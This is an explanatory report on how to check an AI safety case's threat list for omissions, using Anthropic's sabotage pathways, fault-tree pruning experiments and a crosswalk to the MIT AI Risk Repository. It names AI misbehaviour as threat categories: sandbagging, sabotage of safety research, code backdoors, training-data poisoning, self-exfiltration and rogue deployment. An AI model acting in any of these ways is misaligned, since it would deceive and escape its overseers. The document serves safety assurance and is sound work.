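# Checking an AI safety case's threat list against outside risk lists and expert judgment

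## Threat lists in AI safety cases and how omissions undermine them

A safety case is a written argument, built step by step from evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), and aviation, railways and offshore energy adopted it later. The older practice was to show that a design followed prescribed rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that this practice gave companies little reason to assess the safety of the whole system. Since 2024, researchers and developers have been trying to apply safety cases to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

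*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives define "safe enough", the arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope sets the conditions under which the case holds. The developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide whether the system goes ahead. The system is treated as unsafe until the argument is persuasive. The paper also reports a standing criticism that good safety cases are so hard to write and review that poor ones may create false assurance. An incomplete threat list is one possible cause of false assurance.

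### The threat list and the completeness claim

A safety case makes a top-level claim, for example that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This claim is too broad to test directly, so the authors list the ways the system could cause serious harm (the threat list) and argue that the risk from each is low. Together, these arguments show that the total risk is low only if the list omits nothing that would change the conclusion. The premise that it omits nothing of this kind is called the completeness claim, which authors sometimes state and sometimes just assume.

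Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) state the premise explicitly in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Their template is for arguing that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it lacks the ability to help attackers much. They lay out the argument as a tree of claims, and where a claim splits into parts, they add a side-claim that the split is adequate. For the split into broad risk domains, "adequate" means that the developer has identified every major domain and that individually acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable total.

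A safety case that omits one threat can reach the wrong conclusion even if everything it says about the listed threats is true. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative limit of one in ten million per year on the chance that a system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. Suppose a developer lists five threats and correctly shows that each has a yearly chance of one in a hundred million. These add up to half the limit, so the case succeeds. Now suppose that a sixth, unlisted threat has a yearly chance of two in ten million. The true total is two and a half times the limit. Halving the chance of each listed threat would barely help, since the total would only fall from 2.5 to 2.25 in ten million.

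In symbols, with r₁ to rₙ for the risks of the listed threats and u for the risk from everything else:

total risk ≤ r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ + u

The body of a safety case deals with the r terms. The completeness claim is that u is small. A material omission is a threat that makes u large enough to overturn the conclusion.

The same applies to confidence. If a reader is 95% sure that the listed threats are all low and, independently, 70% sure that the list is complete, the chance that both premises hold is about 67%. Even perfect evidence on every listed threat would raise that chance only to 70%.

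### The pathways in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published several editions of a threat list, so readers can see how it has changed. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first edition on October 28, 2025, as practice for obligations that might later arise under the company's safety policy. That edition came with an internal review and a review by METR, an independent evaluator. It covers what the company calls sabotage risk, the risk that a model, acting on its own and against its developer's intentions, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) concluded that this risk was "very low, but not completely negligible" for Claude Opus 4, a leading model in the summer of 2025.

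That conclusion is based partly on a list of nine risk pathways. A risk pathway is a way that a system's properties or behavior could lead to serious harm. For each pathway, Anthropic names the factors that make harm unlikely and grades them weak, moderate or strong.

The list soon lost an entry, leaving eight pathways in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Anthropic's company-wide *Risk Report*, from the same month, also takes sabotage as its first threat model. Another company-wide report followed in August. It keeps the eight pathways but rewords some of them, according to the LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*.

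| Pathway heading, October 2025 | Opus 4.6 report, February 2026 | Company-wide report, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging on safety-relevant R&D | Listed | Listed |
| Targeted sabotage of safety-relevant R&D | Listed | Listed, as "undermining" |
| Code backdoors to help future misaligned models | Listed | Listed |
| Poisoning the training data of future models | Listed | Listed |
| Leaks that sabotage the AI developer | Absent | Absent |
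| Self-exfiltration and autonomous operation | Listed | Listed |
| Persistent rogue internal deployment | Listed | Listed |
| R&D sabotage within other high-resource AI developers | Listed | Listed, as "undermining" |
| Decision sabotage within major governments | Listed | Listed, as "undermining" |

"Leaks that sabotage the AI developer" was not an obvious pathway to drop, because in the pilot Anthropic called it the least well mitigated of the nine and the most likely to lead to a significant incident. It is the only pathway in the pilot's summary table with just one moderate factor against it and no strong one. But Anthropic also judged it the furthest from direct catastrophic harm, which may be why Anthropic dropped it. The definition of sabotage in the Opus 4.6 report may be another reason. It covers a model that exploits, manipulates or tampers with an organisation's systems or decision-making,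 and a leak does not fit that neatly. The report's "Other pathways" section does not mention leaks.

The completeness claim hardly moved when the list got shorter. With nine pathways, Anthropic called the list "sufficiently representative" and expected the "overwhelming majority" of the catastrophic risk in scope to pass through one of them or something similar. With eight, Anthropic wrote that these and similar pathways "collectively cover the vast majority of relevant risk". Both statements can be true if leaks contributed very little to the total. Still, a claim that survives the loss of an entry more or less intact was probably never a tally of the entries. It is a judgement about the whole field of sabotage, and both reports concede that nobody understands that field deeply. (Anthropic has a separate argument that its existing safeguards would also cover pathways it did not list.)

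The pilot also devotes about fourteen pages to the nine pathways and less than one to all the others.

### Three kinds of omission

A threat list can omit a whole category of risk. Goemans and colleagues say that a full safety case would need to cover other domains besides cyber risk, such as CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) risks and loss of control. A developer might cover cyber and CBRN risks but never think about loss of control. The damage from such an omission is likely to be large, because nobody would have designed an evaluation or a safeguard with that category in mind. But there are few categories and most have familiar names, so an outsider has a fair chance of noticing that one is missing.

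A missing pathway within a listed category is harder to see. Had the October 2025 list contained only the eight pathways that later remained, a reader looking for sabotage would have found plenty of it, but nothing would have pointed to leaks. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) addresses a similar threat, scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. Its seven motivating scenarios, described as non-exhaustive, include "Sabotaging military infrastructure", while none of Anthropic's nine headings names the military. A broader heading may cover that scenario, so the difference alone does not prove a material omission, but it does show that two careful groups can divide much the same threat into different entries.

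A threat list can also miss harm that comes from two threats together, even when both are on the list and each has a sound argument that its risk is low. The Opus 4.6 report identifies one such combination. Under "Self-exfiltration and autonomous operation", Anthropic notes that this pathway would amplify some of the risks of misuse by people. The pilot's entry under the same heading doesn't mention this. Eight pathways already form 28 pairs and 56 triples. If each r in the formula above was estimated as though the other threats were absent, any risk that combinations add belongs to u.

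Unlike other omissions, a scope exclusion is deliberate and stated. Anthropic's sabotage reports exclude threats in which intentional harmful actions by humans play a central role. Balesni and colleagues exclude misuse, along with misalignment and scheming that are unlikely to be catastrophic. Readers may disagree with such exclusions, but they can see what is left out and ask who is covering it. An exclusion can become misleading when someone quotes the top-level claim without its scope, so that "very low sabotage risk" becomes "very low risk". The omission of the leaks pathway from the Opus 4.6 report is hard to classify. Anthropic had analysed the pathway at length four months earlier, so this was not an oversight, but the report's scope statement includes threats "caused largely by model actions", and a leak by a model is one of those. The report could have declared the exclusion in one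 sentence.

### What safety case authors concede about completeness

The people who write safety cases for frontier AI are mostly frank about this weakness. Goemans and colleagues close their template with a question they leave open, "Have we identified all relevant risk models?", and call dealing with that kind of uncertainty perhaps the core challenge for the field. (A risk model, in their usage, combines an attacker, a means of harm and a target.)

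The template by Goemans and colleagues divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. Every attack is one or the other, so no evidence is needed to show that the split is complete. A developer can list conventional attacks and test for them, but nobody can list attacks of a kind not yet seen. For these, the template relies on monitoring after release and on procedures for revising the safety case and taking the model offline. Goemans and colleagues record two defeaters (specific reasons to doubt the claim): harm may arrive faster than monitors can respond, and developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. Feakins and colleagues also object that the claim about novel attacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument to connect the two.

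Goemans and colleagues ask developers to justify their choice of risk models by citing authoritative outside work or having outsiders validate their own models. They warn that even then, some methods of attack may be missing because governments keep them secret. Lower in the argument tree, they also assume, without support, two claims about the completeness of the testing.

Balesni and colleagues describe the same problem in arguments that a system is unable to do harm. Such an argument begins with a map of the capabilities that harm would require, and the map has to include all the relevant ones. They recommend putting substantial resources into threat modelling, bringing in diverse experts and updating the map as new research comes in. They also state that "there is no agreed upon procedure to ensure completeness of threat modeling".

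Two papers from 2026 suggest that the matter is still unsettled. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older discipline of safety assurance, treat hazard identification as the foundation of a safety case, and they find it unclear which hazardous events a frontier AI developer should identify. For example, goal misspecification, where a system ends up with an unintended goal, is a well-established hazard. They ask who decides whether it belongs on the list whenever it occurs, only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage, or only in a superintelligent system that is scheming. The dispute is therefore partly about what a list should contain, which no search technique can settle.

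Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) focus more on method in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Their open problems include how to identify unknown risks and sources of risk that arise from complex interactions, both of which existing techniques capture poorly. They also include how to identify events with no precedent, since incident databases lean towards whatever drew public attention. They note that many companies' frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and pay less systematic attention to how it is deployed and what it has access to. They also repeat others' warning that risk taxonomies help to reduce blind spots but can give a misleading sense of completeness.

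AI companies make few written commitments to look for unknown risks. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared how eight AI companies look for such risks, using safety frameworks dated between April and September of that year. Meta had the most definite procedure: it would hold workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes or threat scenarios, then carry out new assessments for any they found. Google DeepMind undertook to keep assessing whether severe risks might arise in other domains, and used its early-warning evaluations partly to detect novel risks. OpenAI mentioned adversarial testing, red-teaming (staged attacks on the company's own systems) and bug bounties in its framework. Anthropic had similar programmes, but specified no measures in its policy for identifying new risk domains before a model's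 release. Such programmes are good at finding new weaknesses in known defences, but they probably would not reveal an entire missing category of risk, because testers usually start from a brief that says what to attack. xAI had no explicit process for unknown risks, though it stressed building more realistic test environments. The institute found no public safety framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. The comparison covers only written commitments, and a company may well do more than it writes down.

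## How much a check that finds nothing should reassure

There is no agreed procedure for writing a complete threat list, so developers and reviewers have to check the finished list for gaps. They can compare it with a published catalogue of risks or give it to an outside expert. If the check finds nothing, either the list has no serious gap or the check missed one. The less often the check would miss a real gap, the more reassuring this result is.

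### The formula for a clean result

The calculation uses two numbers. The prior probability, p, is the chance, judged before the check, that the list has a material omission. The detection rate, d, is the chance that the check finds a material omission if there is one.

If 50 of 100 safety cases have a material omission (p = 0.5), a check with d = 0.3 finds the problem in 15 of those 50 and misses it in 35. It also finds nothing in the other 50, which have no material omission. That makes 85 clean results, of which 35 (about 41%) are for safety cases with a material omission. A check with d = 0.9 would miss only 5, so 5 of its 55 clean results (about 9%) would be for safety cases with a material omission.

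In symbols, the chance that an omission exists and the check misses it is p(1 − d). The chance that there is no omission is 1 − p. Both lead to a clean result, so the total chance of a clean result is (1 − p) + p(1 − d), which simplifies to 1 − pd. Dividing the chance of a missed omission by this total gives

probability of a material omission after a clean result = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

| Prior probability (p) | After a clean result, d = 0.3 | d = 0.6 | d = 0.9 |
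|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.29 |

A weak check barely moves the number, whatever the starting point. Strong conclusions need a very good check: to get from 50% down to 1%, d has to be about 0.99. (Several checks together can do more than one, but only to the extent that they don't share blind spots.)

The formula assumes that checking a complete list always gives a clean result. Real checks turn up many candidates that are duplicates or trivial, so "clean" has to mean that someone examined every candidate and found none of them material. If a reviewer names a material threat missing from the list, but the developer wrongly persuades the reviewer that it doesn't matter, the check has failed to detect it. Such failures lower d just as much as failing to think of the threat does.

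Search and rescue teams use the same formula. *Cognition in the woods* (Hill, 2012), a study of search planners, sets it out in an appendix. Planners divide the search area into segments and give each one a probability of containing the lost person. When a team searches a segment and finds nobody, the planners lower that segment's probability according to how thorough the search was. They also give some probability to the "rest of the world", everywhere outside the search area. Nobody looks there, so its probability rises each time a team finds nobody.

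### Different detection rates for different omissions

A check can be good at finding missing categories of threat, since most have familiar names, but it will almost never find a category that nobody has catalogued yet. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the example of the pesticide DDT, which came into widespread use before scientists had considered its side effects.

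The detection rate for missing pathways depends on how finely the reviewer's knowledge or catalogue divides the category. A reviewer cannot use a catalogue with one entry for "loss of control" to discover that a developer has covered seven routes to it and forgotten an eighth.

Combinations of threats are probably the hardest for a check to find, because most lists take threats one at a time. Slovic and colleagues recount that a single fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because the electrical cables for several safety systems ran too close together. A list with a separate entry for each cooling system's failure would have looked complete without covering a fire that damaged all five.

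The figures below are invented, but they show how much the differences matter. They assume that the list has at most one material omission.

| Kind of omission | Probability before the check | Detection rate | Probability after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing category | 10% | 0.8 | 2% |
| Missing pathway | 25% | 0.3 | 21% |
| Missing combination | 15% | 0.05 | 17% |
| Any of these | 50% | 0.325 | 40% |

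The check has nearly ruled out missing categories but has done little to rule out other omissions. The chance of a missing combination has even risen slightly, as it does for the "rest of the world", because any omission is now more likely to be of a kind the check was unlikely to find. (If a list could have several omissions, each independent of the others, that chance would fall instead, but only to about 14%.) A reviewer who reports a clean result should therefore say which kinds of omission the check could find.

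### Measuring the detection rate

One way to estimate d is to delete threats from a list on purpose and count how many the reviewers restore. An organiser deletes some entries and edits the remaining text so that no cross-reference reveals them. Reviewers then carry out the check as usual, without knowing what was deleted. To cover all three kinds of omission, the organiser can delete a whole category, one pathway, and a remark about a combination, such as Anthropic's note that self-exfiltration would amplify some misuse risks.

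Software engineers have long used the same idea, called fault seeding. They plant known faults in a copy of a program and give it to testers who don't know where the faults are. If the testers find 15 of 20 planted faults, their detection rate is roughly 75%. If they also find 30 faults that nobody planted, the program probably had about 40 of those, so about 10 remain. This estimate depends on the assumption that planted faults are as hard to find as natural ones.

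That assumption is more doubtful for threat lists. A seeded-omission test will tend to overstate d, because an organiser can delete only threats that somebody has already thought of, while the most important omissions may be threats that nobody has. Using a published list makes this worse. Anthropic's sabotage pathways have been public since October 2025, so a reviewer might restore "Code backdoors to help future misaligned models" from memory, and a language model might have been trained on the list. An unpublished draft would be a fairer test.

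Reviewers may also try harder when they suspect that threats have been deleted from the list. The organiser can reduce this by mixing shortened lists with untouched ones, which also shows how often reviewers report gaps that aren't there. Someone also has to decide beforehand what counts as restoring a deleted threat, because an answer as vague as "The model might misuse its access" could match almost any of them.

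A small test also gives only a rough estimate of d. If reviewers restore six of eight deleted threats, the best estimate of d is 0.75, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.97. With p = 0.5, the chance of an omission after a clean result could then be anything from 3% to 39%. To be 95% confident that d is at least 0.9, an organiser would need reviewers to restore 29 out of 29 deleted threats. A list of eight or nine pathways is too short for that, so the test would have to cover several lists. Asking more reviewers about the same few threats helps less, since a threat that one reviewer finds obscure is likely to be obscure to the others.

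The share of threats restored is also the chance that the check will detect a single omission. If a list has three omissions and the check has an independent 0.3 chance of finding each, it will find at least one about 66% of the time. Finding nothing is therefore stronger evidence against several omissions than against one.

### The car that would not start

In experiments published in 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein deleted entries from a list in this way. They used a fault tree, a diagram that branches from a failure to its possible causes, for a car that would not start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems".

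Ninety-three people saw the full tree, 29 saw one without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. Everyone had to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car failed to start, and estimate how many delays came from each branch. The estimates had to add up to 100. The instructions included a warning that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

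If people noticed that branches were missing from the tree, they would move those branches' whole share into "all other problems". Participants who saw the full tree gave 7.8% to "all other problems" and 39.0% to starting, ignition and mischief combined. The group whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have given 46.8% to "all other problems", but they gave it 14.0%. Most of the missing share went to the causes still listed. The battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%, and the fuel system's from 19.3% to 30.9%.

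The researchers repeated the study with professional car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw the tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches.

| Participants and deleted branches | "All other problems", full tree | Pruned tree | What it should have been | Part of the missing share that reached "all other problems" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
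| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the deletions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, since on the same pruned tree the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share to where it belonged and the students only 16%. But the groups of mechanics were small, and the mechanics still missed more than half of that share. Later work on this effect, which psychologists came to call pruning bias, fits this reading. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than those who knew less, but they too failed to adjust fully for the omissions.

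None of these percentages is a detection rate, because nobody asked the participants to name the missing causes. A mechanic asked to name them would probably have thought of the ignition within seconds. The experiments are closer to a weaker check, in which someone reads a threat list and decides whether it looks complete. The results are discouraging for that check, because the participants had been warned that the list was incomplete and had a line on the page for anything missing.

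A second study by the same researchers replicated the result with students. It also found that people who saw a pruned tree judged starting failure from all causes to be less likely than people who saw the full tree did. If threat lists work the same way, a developer who forgets a threat may also make the total risk seem lower to readers.

### Competing explanations

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, set out to test three explanations for why people lose track of what a list leaves out. The availability explanation is that the missing causes don't come to mind. The ambiguity explanation is that people do think of a missing cause but file it under a branch that is still in the fault tree, as when someone counts an ignition fault as a battery problem. The credibility explanation is that people trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important.

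Availability, ambiguity and credibility would each call for a different remedy in a review of a threat list. Prompts and brainstorming help with availability. Tighter definitions of each pathway help with ambiguity, a real danger with headings as broad as "Self-exfiltration and autonomous operation". If the problem is credibility, it may help to hide the developer's name from reviewers, though that would be hard with a well-known model.

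*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* proposes that people start by dividing probability equally among the options they see, then adjust too little for what they know. This explanation has little to do with memory or trust. An equal split gives "all other problems" about 14% with seven branches and 25% with four. If people do start this way, its share would rise somewhat on a pruned tree even if nobody thought about the missing branches. Some of the modest rise in the 1978 results may therefore not reflect any awareness of the deletions.

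In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler explain the fault-tree results as part of a broader theory that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so the same event seems more likely when its description spells out more of the ways it could happen. "Some other threat" gives almost no detail, so on this theory people will underestimate its probability. But the effect isn't universal. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski compared judgements of general and more detailed descriptions of the same events, varying how typical the named examples were, and their results went against the theory's prediction. Adding a few odd examples to "some other threat" may therefore not be enough to correct a reader's estimate.

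### Choosing the prior probability

These findings bear on p as well as d. Whoever estimates p will usually have read the threat list already, and is likely to set p too low as a result. Stated confidence is also a poor guide to p. In another experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 73% of the time. If an author who is "99% sure" that a list is complete were equally overconfident, p would be 0.27 instead of 0.01. If a check with d = 0.3 then found nothing, the chance of an omission would be about 21% instead of 0.7%.

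Experts can do better where they have had the chance to learn. *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits* (Strigini, 1996), a survey of psychological research for safety engineers, suggests that an expert who calls a fault tree complete is probably relying on past experience of complete and incomplete trees for similar problems. To gain that skill, a person needs to see many cases and find out which judgements were wrong. Reviewers of frontier AI safety cases have had few cases to learn from, and they get no feedback from catastrophes that haven't happened. Seeded-omission tests could provide some feedback, because the organiser knows what is missing.

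Hill tested whether people with relevant experience would change their minds after considering the alternatives. He showed 32 trained search planners a map and told them about a fictional deer hunter who had gone missing. At first, they put the probability that the hunter was outside the search area at 0.17 on average. Half of them then considered five routes by which he could have left the area, and the other half considered five segments inside it. The first group's average estimate that he was outside rose from 0.19 to 0.22, and the second group's fell from 0.16 to 0.14. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but only 11 of the 32 planners raised their estimate for the possibility they had just examined. Because the case was fictional, nobody can say which estimates were better.

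Planners who had given the outside as a whole a probability of 0.19 gave its five exit routes a total of 0.72 when they estimated each one separately. That total is probably too high, since people also overestimate when they judge possibilities one by one (the estimates for the five segments inside the area added up to more than 1). Hill suggests that planners could consider the "rest of the world" before the search area, but he warns that this might lead them to abandon the right area too soon. As a compromise, he proposes that half the planners start with the inside and half with the outside.

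## Mapping a threat list onto an AI risk repository

The fault-tree experiments suggest that people are bad at noticing what a list leaves out. Reviewers can rely less on memory if they compare the threat list with an external list, a catalogue of AI risks compiled by someone other than the developer. A crosswalk is a table that matches entries of the threat list to entries of the external list and shows which entries have no match.

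### The procedure

Reviewers start by choosing an external catalogue of risks, ideally before they read the threat list, so that they don't pick one that suits it. They should ask whether the developer used the same catalogue to write the threat list. If so, the two will agree even if both miss the same threats. Reviewers should also record the catalogue's version and date, because catalogues change.

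Next, reviewers decide how finely to match. The largest catalogue, the AI Risk Repository from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has 7 domains, 24 subdomains and more than 1,700 individual entries. Almost any threat list will look complete at the domain level, while matching every entry takes a lot of work, much of it on near-duplicates. Subdomains are a reasonable place to start. Reviewers should match definitions rather than headings, because authors use the same word for different things. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "privacy", which can mean that a model doesn't leak its training data or that citizens are free from government surveillance.

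Two people then do the matching separately and compare results. Raw agreement overstates their consistency because they would agree on some subdomains by chance. If each marks 7 of the 24 subdomains as matched and they agree on 20 of the 24, their raw agreement is 83%, but two people who each marked 7 at random would agree on about 59%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement. Here it is (0.83 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59), or about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A subdomain should stay open if either person thinks it is unmatched, since an unnecessary discussion does much less harm than a missed threat.

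The pair record catalogue entries with no match in the threat list, which may be gaps in that list. They also record threats with no match in the catalogue, which are a sign that the catalogue is out of date or too coarse. This matters to anyone planning to rely on it.

Finally, the reviewers class each unmatched catalogue entry as a scope exclusion, irrelevant, or an omission, and should give a written reason each time. For a scope exclusion, they should be able to quote the sentence in the safety case that declares it. An entry is irrelevant if the system could not cause the harm, or if the entry isn't a route to harm at all. Anything else is an omission, and the reviewers still have to judge whether it is material. A tool that the MIT team released in 2026 can help. According to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*, users can see the risks, real incidents and governance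 documents for any subdomain side by side. A record of real incidents would make it harder to defend classing an entry as irrelevant.

CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes an existing large-scale example of this kind of mapping. The MIT team and CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, mapped over 1,000 AI governance documents to several taxonomies, including one of AI risks.

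### How the MIT team built the Repository

Slattery and colleagues collected existing lists of AI risks rather than writing a new one. In April 2024 they searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, and seven preprint servers for English-language documents that proposed a framework or taxonomy of AI risks. Together with citation searches and expert suggestions, these searches produced 17,288 records.

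Two people screened titles and abstracts with software that learns from their decisions and ranks likely candidates first. They stopped after 7,945 records, when the software's stopping rules suggested that little of use remained, and left the other 9,343 unread. They then read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Fewer than half of these (21) came from the database search, while 13 came from following citations and 9 from experts.

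The team also tested the screening software's detection rate with four key papers that it should have brought up. Three appeared, but a bug had left the fourth several thousand places down the queue. The team switched to a different model, which put that paper among the first two records. They might not have noticed the problem without a known paper to look for.

Five researchers copied the risks from each document into a database, keeping the original wording. By December 2025, experts and others had recommended 122 more documents, of which 31 qualified, bringing the total to 74 documents and 1,725 entries. The database has far fewer distinct threats than entries because the team counted both broad categories, such as "privacy risks", and the narrower risks within them, and many frameworks list the same risks.

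To sort the entries, the team then tried to fit them into an existing taxonomy, changed the taxonomy where they did not fit, and repeated this until it worked. They did this twice because some frameworks sort risks by cause and others by type of harm. The Causal Taxonomy, based on a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, classifies each risk by three questions: whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the cause is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. Each question also has an "other" option.

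The Domain Taxonomy began as a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which had six areas. The entries that did not fit those areas mostly concerned AI system safety, attacks on AI systems, competition between developers, or failures of governance. The final version has seven domains.

| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | 1.1 Unfair discrimination; 1.2 Toxic content; 1.3 Unequal performance across groups |
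| 2. Privacy and security | 2.1 Compromise of privacy; 2.2 Security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| 3. Misinformation | 3.1 False or misleading information; 3.2 Pollution of the information ecosystem |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; 4.3 Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use; 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy |
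| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6.1 Power centralization; 6.2 Inequality and job quality; 6.3 Human effort losing its value; 6.4 Competitive dynamics; 6.5 Governance failure; 6.6 Damage to the environment |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals; 7.2 Dangerous capabilities; 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness; 7.4 Lack of transparency; 7.5 AI welfare and rights; 7.6 Multi-agent risks |

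The team could place 1,506 of the 1,725 entries (87%) in this taxonomy. The rest were too vague or did not describe a risk.

### Versions and coverage

The first version of the Repository came out in August 2024 with about 770 entries from 43 frameworks. Later versions added 13 frameworks in December 2024, nine in April 2025 and nine in December 2025. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) announced the last of these, Version 4, with over 1,700 coded risks. The initiative's website listed no later version as of November 2026, and MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* still had the older totals of more than 1,600 risks from more than 65 frameworks.

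The Repository also shows that a typical framework covers little of the field. In 2024, according to MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), the average framework mentioned 34% of the Repository's then 23 subdomains. The most comprehensive, by Iason Gabriel and colleagues, mentioned about 70%, and nearly a quarter of the frameworks mentioned less than 20%. The April 2025 revision of the preprint, *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), and the March 2026 journal paper give newer figures.

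| | August 2024 | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents reviewed | 43 | 65 | 74 |
| Subdomains | 23 | 24 | 24 |
| Average coverage | 34% | 8 of 24 (33%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| Fullest coverage | about 70% | 19 of 24 (79%) | 20 of 24 (83%) |

(The preprint prints 70% next to "19 out of 24", probably a leftover from the first version.)

The average has hardly changed. Many of the frameworks were meant to cover only language models or generative AI, so low coverage is not necessarily a fault. But a reviewer who used a single framework with average coverage as the external list would get no prompt to consider 16 of the 24 subdomains, so a combined list like the Repository is a much safer choice.

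### A worked crosswalk

Anthropic's company-wide *Risk Report* of February 2026 is a good example because it contains both broad threat models and detailed pathways. The report assesses four threat models. One is sabotage, with the eight pathways. Another is automated research and development (R&D), which could upset the balance of power within and between countries, or lead to catastrophe if the AI systems involved had dangerous goals. The other two concern chemical and biological weapons: existing types that individuals or small groups might make, and novel types that better-resourced groups might make.

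The table below matches these to the Repository's subdomains. One person did the matching as an illustration, and a second person would probably change some of the entries in the right-hand column.

| Threat model or pathway | Best match | Also touches |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, general definition | 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals | 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness |
| Diffuse sandbagging on safety-relevant R&D | 7.1 | None |
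| Targeted sabotage of safety-relevant R&D | 7.1 | None |
| Code backdoors to help future misaligned models | 7.1 | 2.2 Security vulnerabilities |
| Poisoning the training data of future models | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| Self-exfiltration and autonomous operation | 7.1 | 2.2; 7.2 Dangerous capabilities |
| Persistent rogue internal deployment | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| R&D sabotage within other high-resource AI developers | 7.1 | None |
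| Decision sabotage within major governments | 7.1 | 5.2 Loss of human agency |
| Automated R&D | 7.2 Dangerous capabilities | 6.1 Power centralization; 7.1 |
| Non-novel chemical and biological weapons | 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 7.2 |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | 4.2 | 7.2 |

The numbers follow the journal paper. The project's website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, lists fraud as 4.2 and cyberattacks and weapons as 4.3, so matching by number alone could lead to the wrong category.

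Three subdomains have a best match, and four more appear only in the right-hand column. Another 17 don't appear at all and still need a class.

| Unmatched subdomains | Provisional class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 2.1, 3.1, 3.2, 4.3, 5.1, 6.2, 6.3, 6.6 | Scope exclusion | Anthropic limits the report to a few catastrophic risks and says that its usage policy and other research deal with other concerns |
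| 6.5 Governance failure, 7.4 Lack of transparency | Irrelevant | These make other threats harder to control, but are not themselves routes from this system to harm |
| 7.5 AI welfare and rights | Irrelevant | The report is about harm that AI systems cause, not harm to them |
| 4.1 Disinformation and surveillance, 6.4 Competitive dynamics, 7.6 Multi-agent risks | Possible omission | The stated scope does not clearly exclude them |

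Anthropic may have good answers to questions about the three possible omissions. It counts the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as catastrophic, and mass surveillance or political manipulation could conceivably lead to that. For competitive dynamics, the report has a section called "Acceleration dynamics", though it is not one of the four threat models. For multi-agent risks, Anthropic discusses "Limited opportunity for collusion" in arguing that Claude could not undermine the tests of its alignment. But the Repository's definition also covers cascading failures and new security weaknesses that arise when many AI systems interact, and a reviewer could reasonably ask whether anyone considered those.

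A subdomain can have a match and still be only partly covered. Subdomain 4.2 has two matches, both about chemical and biological weapons, but it also includes cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons. None of the four threat models is about people using Claude for those, and simply marking 4.2 as covered would hide the omission. Anthropic may have left these threats out on purpose, since the report has an appendix on its criteria for choosing threat models.

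The match with 7.3 (lack of capability or robustness) also points to a plausible gap between the threat model and its pathways. Anthropic's description of sabotage includes models that "make more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations", but all eight pathways describe some sort of misaligned behaviour. None covers an aligned model that ruins an important safety experiment by accident. This gap came to light only because the definitions were side by side.

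### Missing pathways and coarse categories

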